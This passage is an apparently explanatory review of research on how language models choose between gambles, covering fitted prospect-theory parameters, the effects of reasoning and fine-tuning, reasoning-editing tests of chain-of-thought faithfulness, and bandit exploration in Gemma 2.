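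Swapping the order of the options and changing gains to losses both strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. When gains become losses, a model counts as consistent if it reverses its choice, taking A among gains and B among losses. People were more consistent than the conversational models in both cases. Reversing the choice isn't specific to expected value, however, since the version of prospect theory the researchers fitted also predicts an exact reversal.

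Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that shift. Claude Haiku's choices moved away from expected value with either type of explanation, while those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed.

When the models were given histories of outcomes instead of stated probabilities, the frontier reasoning models' choices changed moderately, and the conversational models' choices moved far from expected value. The open reasoning models, which are smaller, also agreed with expected value much less. So even a model that maximises expected value when it is given the probabilities may not do so when it has to estimate them.

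### The fitted formula

Ge and colleagues fit two versions of prospect theory to the choices, each with four parameters. Both have an exponent σ for payoffs and a probability parameter γ. The standard version adds a loss weight λ and a choice sensitivity β. The main version drops λ and has separate sensitivities for gains and losses. They estimate the parameters by minimising the mean squared difference between predicted and observed choice proportions, with every parameter restricted to the range from 0.01 to 1,000.

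These are some of the standard version's results for gambles with stated probabilities.

| | σ | λ | γ | β | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.33 | 1000 | 1.16 | 1000 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 1000 | 0.86 | 1000 | 0.98 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 150 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| People | 0.04 | 66 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.004 |

The square root of the error is about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 23 for GPT-4.1. But the error alone can mislead. It is lower for people than for DeepSeek-R1, even though the correlation is much worse for people. People's choice proportions probably varied little from question to question, so even a crude prediction came close.

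GPT-4.1's poor fit could come from an effect of option order rather than a different way of valuing gambles. The formula makes the same prediction for both orders of the options. Suppose a model takes one gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 44% when it comes second. The best single prediction is 67%, which misses both proportions by 23 points, giving a mean squared error of 0.053. An order effect of that size could account for all of GPT-4.1's error. Adding a constant for position to the formula would show how much of the gap between the two groups remains.

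### Estimates at the search limits

Three of the estimates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 are exactly at a limit of the search. Taken literally, GPT-5.1's λ means that losses count a thousand times as much as gains and that the model would turn down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $1, which is hard to believe. In the affect study, Marks and Vollberg offered GPT-5.2, a closely related model, many gambles that combined a gain with a loss. Across all the gambles in the study, it accepted 99.2% of those with the higher expected value and 2.6% of those with the lower.

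The estimate is so strange because measuring a loss weight requires pairs that combine gains with losses, and none of the three does. Choices among losses depend only on the product of λ and β. Only the gain questions can determine β separately, so λ shows only how much more decisive the model is about losses than about gains. For GPT-4.1, the λ of 0.01 similarly means that the formula can hardly predict the model's choices among losses, not that the model is indifferent to losing money.

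β reaches its limit for another reason. If a model always chooses the better option, a higher β always improves the fit, because it brings the predicted probability closer to 1. Pair 1 makes this visible. With payoffs scaled so that the larger prize is 1, the expected values differ by only 0.0036. A β of 100 then predicts option A 59% of the time, a β of 1,000 predicts it 97% of the time, and a β of 10,000 practically always. The estimate of 1,000 records where the researchers stopped the search. If fine-tuning appears to raise β from 57 to 1,000, the model has become more decisive, but nobody can say by how much.

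Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, report the opposite extreme. After they told Qwen3 to feel fear, it rejected every gamble, and they report that λ was then impossible to identify. To draw a line in their figure, they used a λ 5% above the largest ratio of gain to loss among the rejected gambles. That value depends on which gambles they offered, but they label it as a stand-in, whereas a table of estimates that lists 1,000 or 4 includes no such warning.

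### Why perfect expected-value choice says little about the parameters

On these three pairs, a chooser with undistorted probabilities picks the option with the higher expected value at any exponent σ from 0.74 to 1.23. The lower bound comes from pair 1, since 0.33 × 100^σ exceeds 0.34 × 96^σ only if σ is above 0.731. The upper bound comes from pair 3, where a higher exponent would make the small chance of 7 more attractive than the larger chance of 4. The range is wider with distorted probabilities.

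This explains an odd pair of results for GPT-5.1. The model is risk-seeking under the standard version of the formula, with an exponent of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16, but risk-averse under the main version, with an exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81. Both sets of estimates favour the higher expected value in all six questions. The 95% intervals published with the main version run from 1.28 to 1.35 for the exponent and from 1.14 to 1.22 for γ, so they exclude that version's own estimates. The researchers obtained the intervals by refitting simulated data, and the refits apparently settled on the other solution. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval for the sensitivity to gains runs from 832 to 832, probably because the search never moved from its starting point, so the zero width does not indicate a precise estimate.

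An expected-value model with a single free parameter, β, would fit nearly as well here. With β at 1,000 and payoffs again scaled within each pair, it gives the better option a probability of at least 97% in every question. Ge and colleagues also fitted this simpler model and obtained a β of 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-4.1, which amounts to choosing at random. They reported no fit statistics for it, so readers can't tell how much the other three parameters add.

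Six questions also can't rule out that a model is using a heuristic. The priority heuristic disagrees with expected value only on pair 2. A cruder rule, which takes the larger prize unless the smaller one is at least twice as likely, agrees with expected value on all three pairs. The same rule with its choices reversed works for losses. A model following this rule would never multiply a payoff by a probability, yet its choices would correlate perfectly with those of the expected-value chooser.

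The histories provide better evidence, at least for the frontier models. Random draws produce many different combinations of payoffs and frequencies, which probably explains why the estimates are much tidier. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1 do seem to compare average payoffs, with exponents of 0.99, 0.98 and 1.01 and γ values of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99.

Questions close to the point of indifference would still narrow down the exponent, even if the model always answers the same question the same way. A researcher could have the model choose between a 50% chance of $100 and a guaranteed amount, using every whole-dollar amount from $40 to $60. If the model switches somewhere between $49 and $51, and doesn't distort the probability, its exponent lies between 0.97 and 1.03.

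### Two versions of one formula

Ge and colleagues prefer the main version because λ and β cannot be separated in questions about losses. But in their experiment the two versions are the same formula with its parameters written differently. Every question has only gains or only losses, so the sensitivity to gains in one version equals β in the other, and the sensitivity to losses equals β times λ. Apart from the effect of the search limits, both versions should therefore give the same exponent and γ.

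The fitted parameters often differ between the standard and main versions. For people, the exponent is 0.04 in the standard version and 0.87 in the main one, with a mean squared error of 0.004 in both. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, γ is 3.59 in the standard version, with a correlation of 0.83, and 0.75 in the main version, with a correlation of 0.64. Either one of the searches missed the best fit, or very different parameter values fit about equally well.

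The estimated effect of mathematical training depends on which version of the formula is used, which is a serious problem for a question about training. The mathematical counterpart of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a γ of 1.03 in the standard version and 0.82 in the main one. The standard version thus suggests that the mathematical model has lost a severe distortion of probabilities, while the main version suggests that it distorts them about as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does. The researchers warn against treating their estimates as precise and recommend relying on robust qualitative comparisons.

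### What the related open models show about training

Ge and colleagues base their conclusion about mathematical training on openly available models that share an origin. The table shows the main version of the formula, fitted to gambles with stated probabilities.

| Model | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
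| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1000 | 403 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1000 | 0.99 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1000 | 1000 | 1.00 |

For the two Qwen pairs, the fits don't establish a parameter change in which only the sensitivity rises and the exponent and γ stay the same. The formula predicts the conversational versions poorly, and at a sensitivity of 0.01 it predicts nothing about their choices among losses, so the fits can't show that these versions followed the same rule with more noise. They also can't show that these versions followed a different rule, because the only alternative outside prospect theory was a formula for regret, which did worse for most of the models.

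The pairs are also not the same model before and after reasoning training, although the paper describes them that way. As noted for the lottery study, Qwen2.5-Math was built by further pre-training the base model, not Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the Think and Instruct versions each have their own supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A difference between the two models in a pair could come from any of these stages.

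The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 help identify which training stage matters. On stated gambles, the 7B Think model already had a correlation of 1.00 after supervised fine-tuning, so later stages could not raise it. With histories, its correlation was 0.61 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.96 after preference tuning and 1.00 after reinforcement learning. The 32B model shows no such rise (0.95, 0.99 and 0.93 after the same three stages). Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of the later stages and suspect that the supervised stage causes the split.

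Their appendix also mentions that the developers started the supervised training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the Think model's supervised checkpoint. In this case, then, the reasoning model came first. Comparing those two checkpoints gives a real before-and-after test, and it runs in the opposite direction:

| Supervised checkpoint | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
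| Think (before) | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1000 | 509 | 1.00 |
| Instruct (after) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 309 | 130 | 0.80 |

Fine-tuning for conversation moved a model's choices away from expected value, so the earlier training on reasoning did not leave a decision rule that survived in every later version. Conversational training may have changed the rule, but its more obvious effect was to change whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

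### Thinking at answer time

A reasoning model can calculate both expected values in its text and then pick the option with the larger one. A conversational model told to reply with one letter has to choose without any written calculation. If that is the main difference, the conversational model might also follow expected value when allowed to write out the calculation.

Tak and colleagues tested models with thinking switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged in a model such as Qwen3. Thinking made choices more consistent with the axioms of expected utility, such as transitivity, and closer to expected value. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble where their expected values crossed. Its estimated exponent was near 1, and it barely distorted probabilities. They did not estimate these parameters with thinking off, because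 the models then often violated even basic requirements of rational choice.

Instructions can also move choices away from expected value. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* allowed GPT-5-Mini to reason but forbade it to calculate expected values. Fitting its choices gave an exponent of 0.447, a γ of 2.888 and a loss weight of 4, apparently the upper limit of that search. These choices are far from expected value, but one can't measure the effect of the ban without a run in which the model was free to calculate.

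The subject of the question also affects whether models calculate expected values. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), language models explained their choices in prose, and other models checked the explanations for calculations. Expected-value calculations were far more common in civilian scenarios than in military ones. Claude with thinking readily calculated for business and career decisions but much less for geopolitical ones, while OpenAI's o3 still calculated often in military scenarios. Training has evidently given some models a procedure that they don't apply in every context.

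To separate the effect of the changed weights from that of the written reasoning, a study would need to test the model before and after training, with each version answering both immediately and after reasoning. If the two versions make the same choices whenever they both reason, training mainly taught the model to start calculating without being asked. If their choices still differ, training changed how the model reasons or what it does with the result. The mathematical explanations in the study by Ge and colleagues can't replace this test, because a model could state its choice first and justify it afterward.

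### How far wording alone moves the estimates

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* provides a comparison for the size of changes after fine-tuning. The researchers gave language models 35 pairs of lotteries, collected 256 answers to each, and estimated an exponent, a loss weight and a probability parameter. To find phrases that a model treats like a given probability, they had it choose between a stated chance of $100 and, for example, a "highly likely" $100, and found the stated chance at which it chose each option half the time. They then replaced the numerical probabilities in the lotteries with these phrases and estimated the parameters again. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

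| Probabilities | σ | λ | γ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in numbers | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 |
| Phrases in the safer option, gains only | 0.569 | 1.340 | 0.778 | 0.127 |
| Phrases in the safer option, all lotteries | 0.564 | 0.953 | 0.812 | 0.129 |
| Phrases in the riskier option | 0.647 | 2.013 | 0.614 | 0.224 |
| Phrases in both options | 0.607 | 1.815 | 0.664 | 0.256 |

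Without any training, the model goes from no loss aversion to counting losses twice as heavily as gains. The last two rows fail the researchers' own standard for a reliable fit, an error of at most 0.20, but λ still ranges from 0.95 to 1.34 among the other three. The bootstrap intervals are much narrower (for example, 0.87 to 1.04 for the lowest estimate) because they reflect only the random variation in answers to a single wording.

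Smaller models changed more. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, γ rose from 0.577 with numbers to 1.332 with phrases in both options, so the model switched from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them. Both fits met the standard. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, λ rose from 0.010 to 4.000, but in one condition its 95% interval covered that entire range, so the data did not constrain λ there.

Some of this movement probably has causes other than wording. The formula in this study has no parameter for choice sensitivity, so if phrases made a model less decisive, the change would have shown up in the other three parameters. The phrases also matched the numbers imperfectly. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 10% was replaced with "somewhat likely", which the model had treated as a 46% chance. The fit used adjusted probabilities to allow for such gaps, but the model was then facing a different lottery.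 Ordinary paraphrases, which keep the numbers, may have less effect, though it can still be large. Buchanan and Foster found that a more compact prompt made their untrained Llama almost risk-neutral.

The broad pattern of choices seems more stable than the parameters. When Ge and colleagues varied the opening words of their prompt in three ways, the reasoning models still correlated with one another at 0.91 on average, but with the conversational models at only 0.31.

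### A control for fine-tuning studies

Before crediting fine-tuning with a new parameter value, a researcher should therefore check that the change is larger than those caused by rewording the prompt. She can write several versions of the prompt with the same payoffs and probabilities, then estimate the parameters for each version before and after training. If λ is 0.95, 1.21 and 1.34 before training, depending on the wording, a single estimate of 1.30 afterward is no evidence of a change. Estimates of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 would be evidence, because even the lowest is well above 1.34.

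She should also subtract the estimates separately for each prompt wording. In this example, the changes are 1.05, 0.99 and 1.06, so training had nearly the same effect under every wording. If they were 1.5, −0.2 and 0.4, training would mainly have changed how the model responds to particular phrases, and the average change would not describe the effect under any one wording.

The best-fitting decision model should also be checked across paraphrases. If, before training, a heuristic fits best under four of ten paraphrases and expected value fits best under the other six, then a switch from one to the other under a single prompt may have nothing to do with training. Some of the paraphrases should look unlike the fine-tuning prompts, because a model can learn a new response to a familiar template and keep its old choices everywhere else.

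## Reinforcement learning on human choices and on expected-value choices

When a model reasons before it answers, its written reasoning might reveal a new decision rule that its choices leave uncertain. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one small model several times on the same gambles but varied the source of the training choices. The choices came from people in the main run and from an expected-value maximiser in a control. The researchers then tracked how the model's written reasoning changed.

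### Rewarding accurate predictions

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues also used in their lottery study. The problems came from choices13k, a large collection of human risky choices. In one problem, people could take $27 for sure or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% took the gamble, which has an expected value of $31.70. The training set had 13,102 problems and the test set had another 1,462, with all repeats of a problem kept in the same set.

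The prompt asked the model to act as a psychological theorist, reason step by step, and then estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. The model wrote twelve answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward:

R = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

Both shares refer to option B. Answers whose percentages did not add up to 100 earned no reward, and answers in the right format, with the reasoning first, earned a bonus. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their problem. In the $27 problem, a prediction of 60% earns 0.89 and one of 90% earns 0.81, so training would favour the first. But it would raise the probability of every token in that answer, including those in sentences that did not influence the prediction.

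For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make two versions that give the percentages without any reasoning. One learned from the whole training text. The other learned only from the human percentages, following the method behind Centaur, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices. These are the errors on the test problems:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mean squared error |
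|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.0694 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 0.0148 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.0144 |
| Centaur-style fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.0155 |

The three trained versions do not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning cut the root-mean-square error from 26 percentage points to 12. Mixture of Theories, an earlier neural network that receives the payoffs and probabilities as numbers, had a root-mean-square error of about 11 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.0113).

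The untrained model apparently did worse than it would have by always answering 50%. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested other language models on 9,831 problems from the same collection, and those models' scores imply that always answering 50% would give an error of about 0.05.

### The same model trained on expected-value choices

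In the control, Zhu and colleagues kept the same base model, problems and training settings, but replaced the human percentages with 100% for the option with the higher expected value and 0% for the other, or 50% each for a tie. A further control used an invented population that preferred options with fewer possible outcomes, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. If one option had a single possible outcome and the other had two, two thirds of this population chose the option with one.

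For the gamble in the $27 problem, the target is therefore 71% with the human data, 100% with the expected-value data and 33% with the fewer-outcomes data. If the sure amount were $35, the expected-value target would fall to 0% and the fewer-outcomes target would stay at 33%. The expected-value and fewer-outcomes targets come from different rules, because no parameter of an expected-value model can make it count outcomes. If prospect theory describes people well, however, the human data and the expected-value data represent two parameter settings of one formula.

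To measure the change in reasoning, Zhu and colleagues split each text from models saved at different points in training into steps and had GPT-4.1 list the psychological concepts in each step. With human data, expected value and risk aversion were the most frequent concepts, each appearing in roughly 29% to 36% of the steps. Loss aversion and a preference for guaranteed outcomes were much less frequent. With expected-value data, the model soon wrote mostly about calculating and comparing expected values. "Rational choice theory" and "all-or-nothing thinking", both rare with human data, became the third and fourth most frequent concepts. Risk aversion still came second, although it no longer helped to predict the targets. Zhu and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt still asked about people.

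They give much less detail about the control's answers. A curve shows the reward rising gradually during training, but they don't report a final error on the test problems. Leaving ties aside, a model that always answers 50% would earn a reward of 0.5. A model that gives 100% to whichever option most people prefer would earn about 0.74, because Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the majority chose the option with the higher expected value in about 74% of problems. A high reward would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses expected value unless the reward was close to 1, and even then the researcher would need to test the model on problems where the likely shortcuts fail.

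The reward also favors extreme answers. If a model assigns an 80% probability to the gamble having the higher expected value, its expected reward is 0.80 for answering 100% but only 0.68 for answering 80%. The scoring formula could therefore make answers more extreme without any improvement in the calculation.

It is doubtful that training introduced the expected-value calculation, since the untrained model already compared expected values in the example that Zhu and colleagues print. Reinforcement learning may have changed only how often the model relied on considerations it already had. Results from a second base model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, also suggest this. Its reasoning lacked expected-value calculations even during training on human choices, and its error after reinforcement learning was 0.0526, about the same as always predicting 50%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same model's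 error was 0.0162. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as support for the view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has.

### Predicting other people and choosing for oneself

All these versions predict what other people choose, and none had to choose a gamble for itself. A decision model fitted to their answers would therefore describe how they predict people will choose, rather than their own preferences. A model could learn to predict that 71% of people take the gamble and still take it every time when offered the choice. Similarly, training on expected-value data rewards the model for predicting that everyone maximises expected value. That prediction is false, and learning to make it need not affect the model's own choices.

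Liu and colleagues tested models on the two tasks with separate prompts, one asking which option a person would choose and the other asking which option the model itself would choose. A third prompt asked for percentages, as Zhu and colleagues did. They tested 2024 models: Llama-3-8B and 70B, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and, for the first prompt only, Claude 3 Opus. The table shows how strongly the answers of three of these models correlated with always choosing the option with the higher expected value.

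| | Predicts a person, no reasoning | Chooses, no reasoning | Predicts a person, with reasoning | Chooses, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

For people, the correlation was 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it predicted that the person would choose the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, far more often than people actually choose it. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models assume people are more rational than they are, a mistake that people also make about one another. The prompt may have encouraged this assumption, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received".

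Predicting and choosing gave very similar correlations here, so these models may have used the same procedure for both. However, training can change how a model predicts without changing how it chooses, because a reward for accurate predictions doesn't score the model's own choices. Training could also change both. Zhu and colleagues mention that a model with supervised training on risk-seeking choices may become more risk-seeking itself. A researcher could test this by asking the untrained model and every trained version to predict choices and to make their own choices on the same gambles. If the version trained on expected-value data chooses the higher expected value for itself more often than the untrained model does, the training has carried over from prediction to choice.

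Liu and colleagues also fitted 18 decision models, including eight heuristics, to GPT-4-Turbo's predictions of people's choices, made without reasoning. Expected value had a mean squared error of 0.161, better than the best heuristic (0.182) and the priority heuristic (0.190). Expected utility and prospect theory both reached 0.114. Mixture of Theories did best at 0.098, with one component that treats probabilities normally and another that ignores them. Liu and colleagues state no penalty for flexibility in these scores, which cover one language model at one time. Fitting the same 18 decision models to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers before and after each kind of training would directly test for structural change, at least in how it predicts people's choices.

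### Expected-value arithmetic that helps predict people

The version trained on human choices often calculated expected values, although people frequently choose the option with the lower expected value. This makes sense if the calculation is one of several inputs. Even a person who does not maximise expected value is more likely to take a gamble worth $60 than one worth $30 when the alternative is $27.

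In earlier work, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024, *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a transformer with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.5*100=+50. The training data contained no human choices and no ordinary language. The researchers then froze the model's weights, gave it the expected-value calculation for each gamble, and used a regression on its internal activations to predict human choice rates. The table gives the share of the variance in choices13k that each predictor explained.

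| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic probabilities and payoffs | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread probabilities and payoffs | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic, but with answers removed and signs scrambled | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |

Training on expected-value arithmetic gave the network representations that predict human choices much better than expected value does. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths also found curves like those of prospect theory in the representations of the network trained on realistic numbers. But those curves can't explain much of its success at predicting human choices, because the network trained on evenly spread numbers had less distorted curves and predicted almost as well.

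The researchers fitted a regression to predict human choices from Arithmetic-GPT's activations, but the model itself never chose between gambles. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a regression on its activations explained 66.2% of the variance in human choices, while the probabilities it gave to the options when asked to choose explained only 14.2%. What a network represents can therefore differ greatly from what determines its choices. Even if fine-tuning improves a model's expected-value arithmetic, we still need to examine its choices to know whether they follow expected value.

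### What the written reasoning can show

One reason to treat the text as evidence of a decision rule is that the model writes its reasoning first, then generates its answer from input that includes that reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects the answer, using the version trained on human choices. They cut the final percentages from the texts of the untrained and trained models and had each model complete the other's text. The table shows the mean squared errors.

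| | Untrained model answers | Trained model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by the untrained model | 0.0694 | 0.0695 |
| Reasoning by the trained model | 0.0212 | 0.0148 |

The trained model loses its whole advantage when it continues from the untrained model's reasoning. The untrained model closes 88% of the gap when given the trained model's reasoning. So the improvement depends on the reasoning text, at least when the model reasons.

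The swap does not show which part of the text matters. Zhu and colleagues removed only the formatted percentages, so the text could still state the final prediction in words, which they describe as a common kind of reasoning step. If a text concludes that most people will take the gamble, either model can turn that sentence into a number without using the calculations before it. Zhu and colleagues also did not repeat the swap with the expected-value version, so the evidence that its text matters is only indirect.

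Several of their other results are reasons for caution. In early runs with a standard version of the training algorithm, the model ended up calculating both expected values in every problem and then always predicting 50%. A count of concepts would have found pure expected-value reasoning, but the answers ignored the result. (Zhu and colleagues solved this by no longer dividing the rewards by their standard deviation.)

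The gap was reversed with the fewer-outcomes data. The reward rose toward 0.97, so predictions were off by about three percentage points on average. But complexity aversion, the only concept that mattered here, rose only from about 16th to about 6th most frequent in the text. A reader who inferred the rule from the most frequent concepts would have missed it.

The supervised versions show that predictions can improve without better reasoning. They normally predicted people's choices as well as the reinforcement-learning version did. When Zhu and colleagues asked them to reason anyway, the frequencies of concepts in their reasoning barely changed during training. Giving this reasoning to the untrained model did not improve its predictions, which had errors of 0.0785 and 0.0728.

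Research on when a model settles on its answer also gives mixed results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reasoning models decide to call an external tool before or after they deliberate. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the network's activations with high confidence before the reasoning, in some cases before its first token. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

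*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a different pattern for a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model answered without reasoning, a classifier could detect the decision beforehand almost perfectly (0.997, where 0.5 is chance). When the model reasoned first, the decision became much easier to detect only near the end of the reasoning, where the score reached 0.976. Neither study used gambles. A model could plausibly settle a familiar yes-or-no decision early but still need written reasoning to calculate a gamble's expected value, such as 0.1 times 92.

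### Editing the reasoning

The way to decide between these accounts for a particular model is to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states the principle: if a model depends on its intermediate steps, changing a step that should matter should change the output predictably. *LIFT* (2025) measures the influence of a step rᵢ as the fall in the log-probability of the original answer a to a question q:

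Influence of rᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here r is the original reasoning and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same text with step i altered. If the edit lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the influence is ln 9 = 2.2. A large value doesn't by itself show that the model used the step as intended, because a strange edit might just disrupt its output. Predicting in advance which new answer the edit should produce is a better test.

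Suppose the version trained on expected-value data correctly writes that the gamble in the $27 problem is worth $31.70. A researcher changes this to $21.70, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model compares the written values, its prediction for the gamble should fall from 100% to 0%. If the prediction stays at 100%, the model may have taken its answer directly from the prompt, or it may have recalculated the gamble's value, in which case the continuation will often show the correction.

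She also needs an edit that should change nothing, such as replacing "$31.70" with "31 dollars and 70 cents". *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares the original task with two edited versions, one that changes an intermediate value and one that preserves the meaning.

Editing other sentences in the model's reasoning can test which rule it follows. If the version trained on expected-value choices follows expected value, replacing "most people dislike risk" with "most people enjoy risk" should not change its prediction. If the prediction does change, the model is not simply following expected value, even if its reasoning often mentions it. In the version trained on human choices, the same edit should raise the predicted share of people who gamble, if the model's remarks about risk aversion affect its predictions.

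The researcher could also replace the $31.70 with a series of values from $20 to $35 and record the prediction each time. An expected-value maximiser's prediction would jump from 0% to 100% at $27, whereas a rule with lower choice sensitivity would produce a gradual rise. If the prediction stayed the same throughout, that would mean the written value has no effect. Repeating the test on the untrained model with the same texts would show whether training made the model respond to expected value for the first time or only more sharply.

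Editing a model's written reasoning tends to overstate how much the model depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups among invented words. When they changed a word in one written step, Qwen3-4B switched to the answer implied by the new word in 88.2% of cases. When they replaced only the model's internal activations at that step and left the text unchanged, it switched in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% when they made the same replacement at a random position. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps, and on six-step chains replacing the activations switched its answer in only 29.7% of cases. Closely related models can therefore differ in how much their answers depend on their reasoning, so the edits have to be tried on the untrained model and on each trained version.

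## Reinforcement learning in tasks where the model must explore

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt contained everything the model needed to compare the options. In a bandit task, the model must learn the payoffs by trying the options. It repeatedly chooses among several, such as coloured buttons, and sees only the payoff of the button it pressed. Each press earns a payoff and also provides information for later presses. A model that always presses the button with the best record so far may never find a better one, while a model that keeps trying new buttons wastes presses on bad ones.

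### Four rules for pressing buttons

Let Nₖ be the number of times the chooser has pressed button k, Qₖ the button's estimated average payoff, and Sₖ the uncertainty about that estimate. Four candidate rules use these quantities in different ways:

Copying: press the button with the largest Nₖ

Greedy choice: press the button with the largest Qₖ among those already tried

Random exploration: P(k) = e^(θQₖ) / Σⱼ e^(θQⱼ)

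Directed exploration: P(k) = e^(θ(Qₖ + φSₖ)) / Σⱼ e^(θ(Qⱼ + φSⱼ))

As before, θ is the choice sensitivity. With random exploration, the chooser sometimes presses an inferior button, whether or not there is anything to learn from it. With directed exploration, the bonus φ makes the chooser more likely to press buttons it knows little about. Suppose a model has pressed three buttons a total of ten times. Let the uncertainty be 1/√N, the sensitivity for random exploration be 5, and the bonus be 1.

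| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Random exploration | Average plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.81 |
| Green | 3 | 0.60 | 63% | 1.18 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.30 | 14% | 1.30 |

A model that copies chooses red, a model that chooses greedily picks green, and a model that uses directed exploration favours blue. A model that uses random exploration mostly picks green but has a real chance of picking either of the other two.

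The last three rules belong to one nested family. Directed exploration becomes random exploration when φ is zero, and random exploration becomes greedy choice as θ grows very large. A model that moves from greedy choice to either kind of exploration has changed parameters within the family. Copying is outside the family because it ignores payoffs.

### How three sizes of Gemma 2 explore

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave this task to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each game had 5, 10 or 20 buttons and lasted 50 presses. Each button had a fixed average payoff between 0 and 1, and in the main setting single payoffs varied around it with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt listed all earlier presses and their payoffs and asked the model to reason briefly before its next choice.

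The researchers measured coverage, the share of buttons that a model had pressed at least once. With ten buttons, the 2B model covered 40% and the two larger models 65%. Without written reasoning, all three covered only about 25%. Coverage hardly grew after the first ten presses, because the models settled on the best button they had found by then. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness.

To test for copying, they wrote histories of a few random presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. They sorted the model's next choice into three groups: the greedy button, the most frequent button (if it was not also the greedy one), and any other. The 2B model chose the most frequent button in up to 96% of cases, while the 27B model did so in only 14% and mostly chose the greedy button.

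A third test compared the 27B model's reasoning with its choices. The researchers asked it to apply the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), a standard form of directed exploration that always presses the button with the highest average plus bonus. The model correctly calculated which button to press in 87% of cases, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. More often it made a greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper gives the share of greedy choices as 58% in one place and 64% in another.

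The way they sorted these choices shows where the model went wrong. They counted a choice as greedy only if it differed from the one UCB prescribed. Among buttons already tried, the greedy choice and UCB's choice are always the same, so a choice counted as greedy means that UCB prescribed an untried button and the model avoided it. The 27B model may therefore have been following UCB except for a reluctance to press new buttons. The mismatch appears in the model's choices, which matters because written reasoning is uncertain evidence of a decision rule, as the previous section explained.

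### Before and after reinforcement learning

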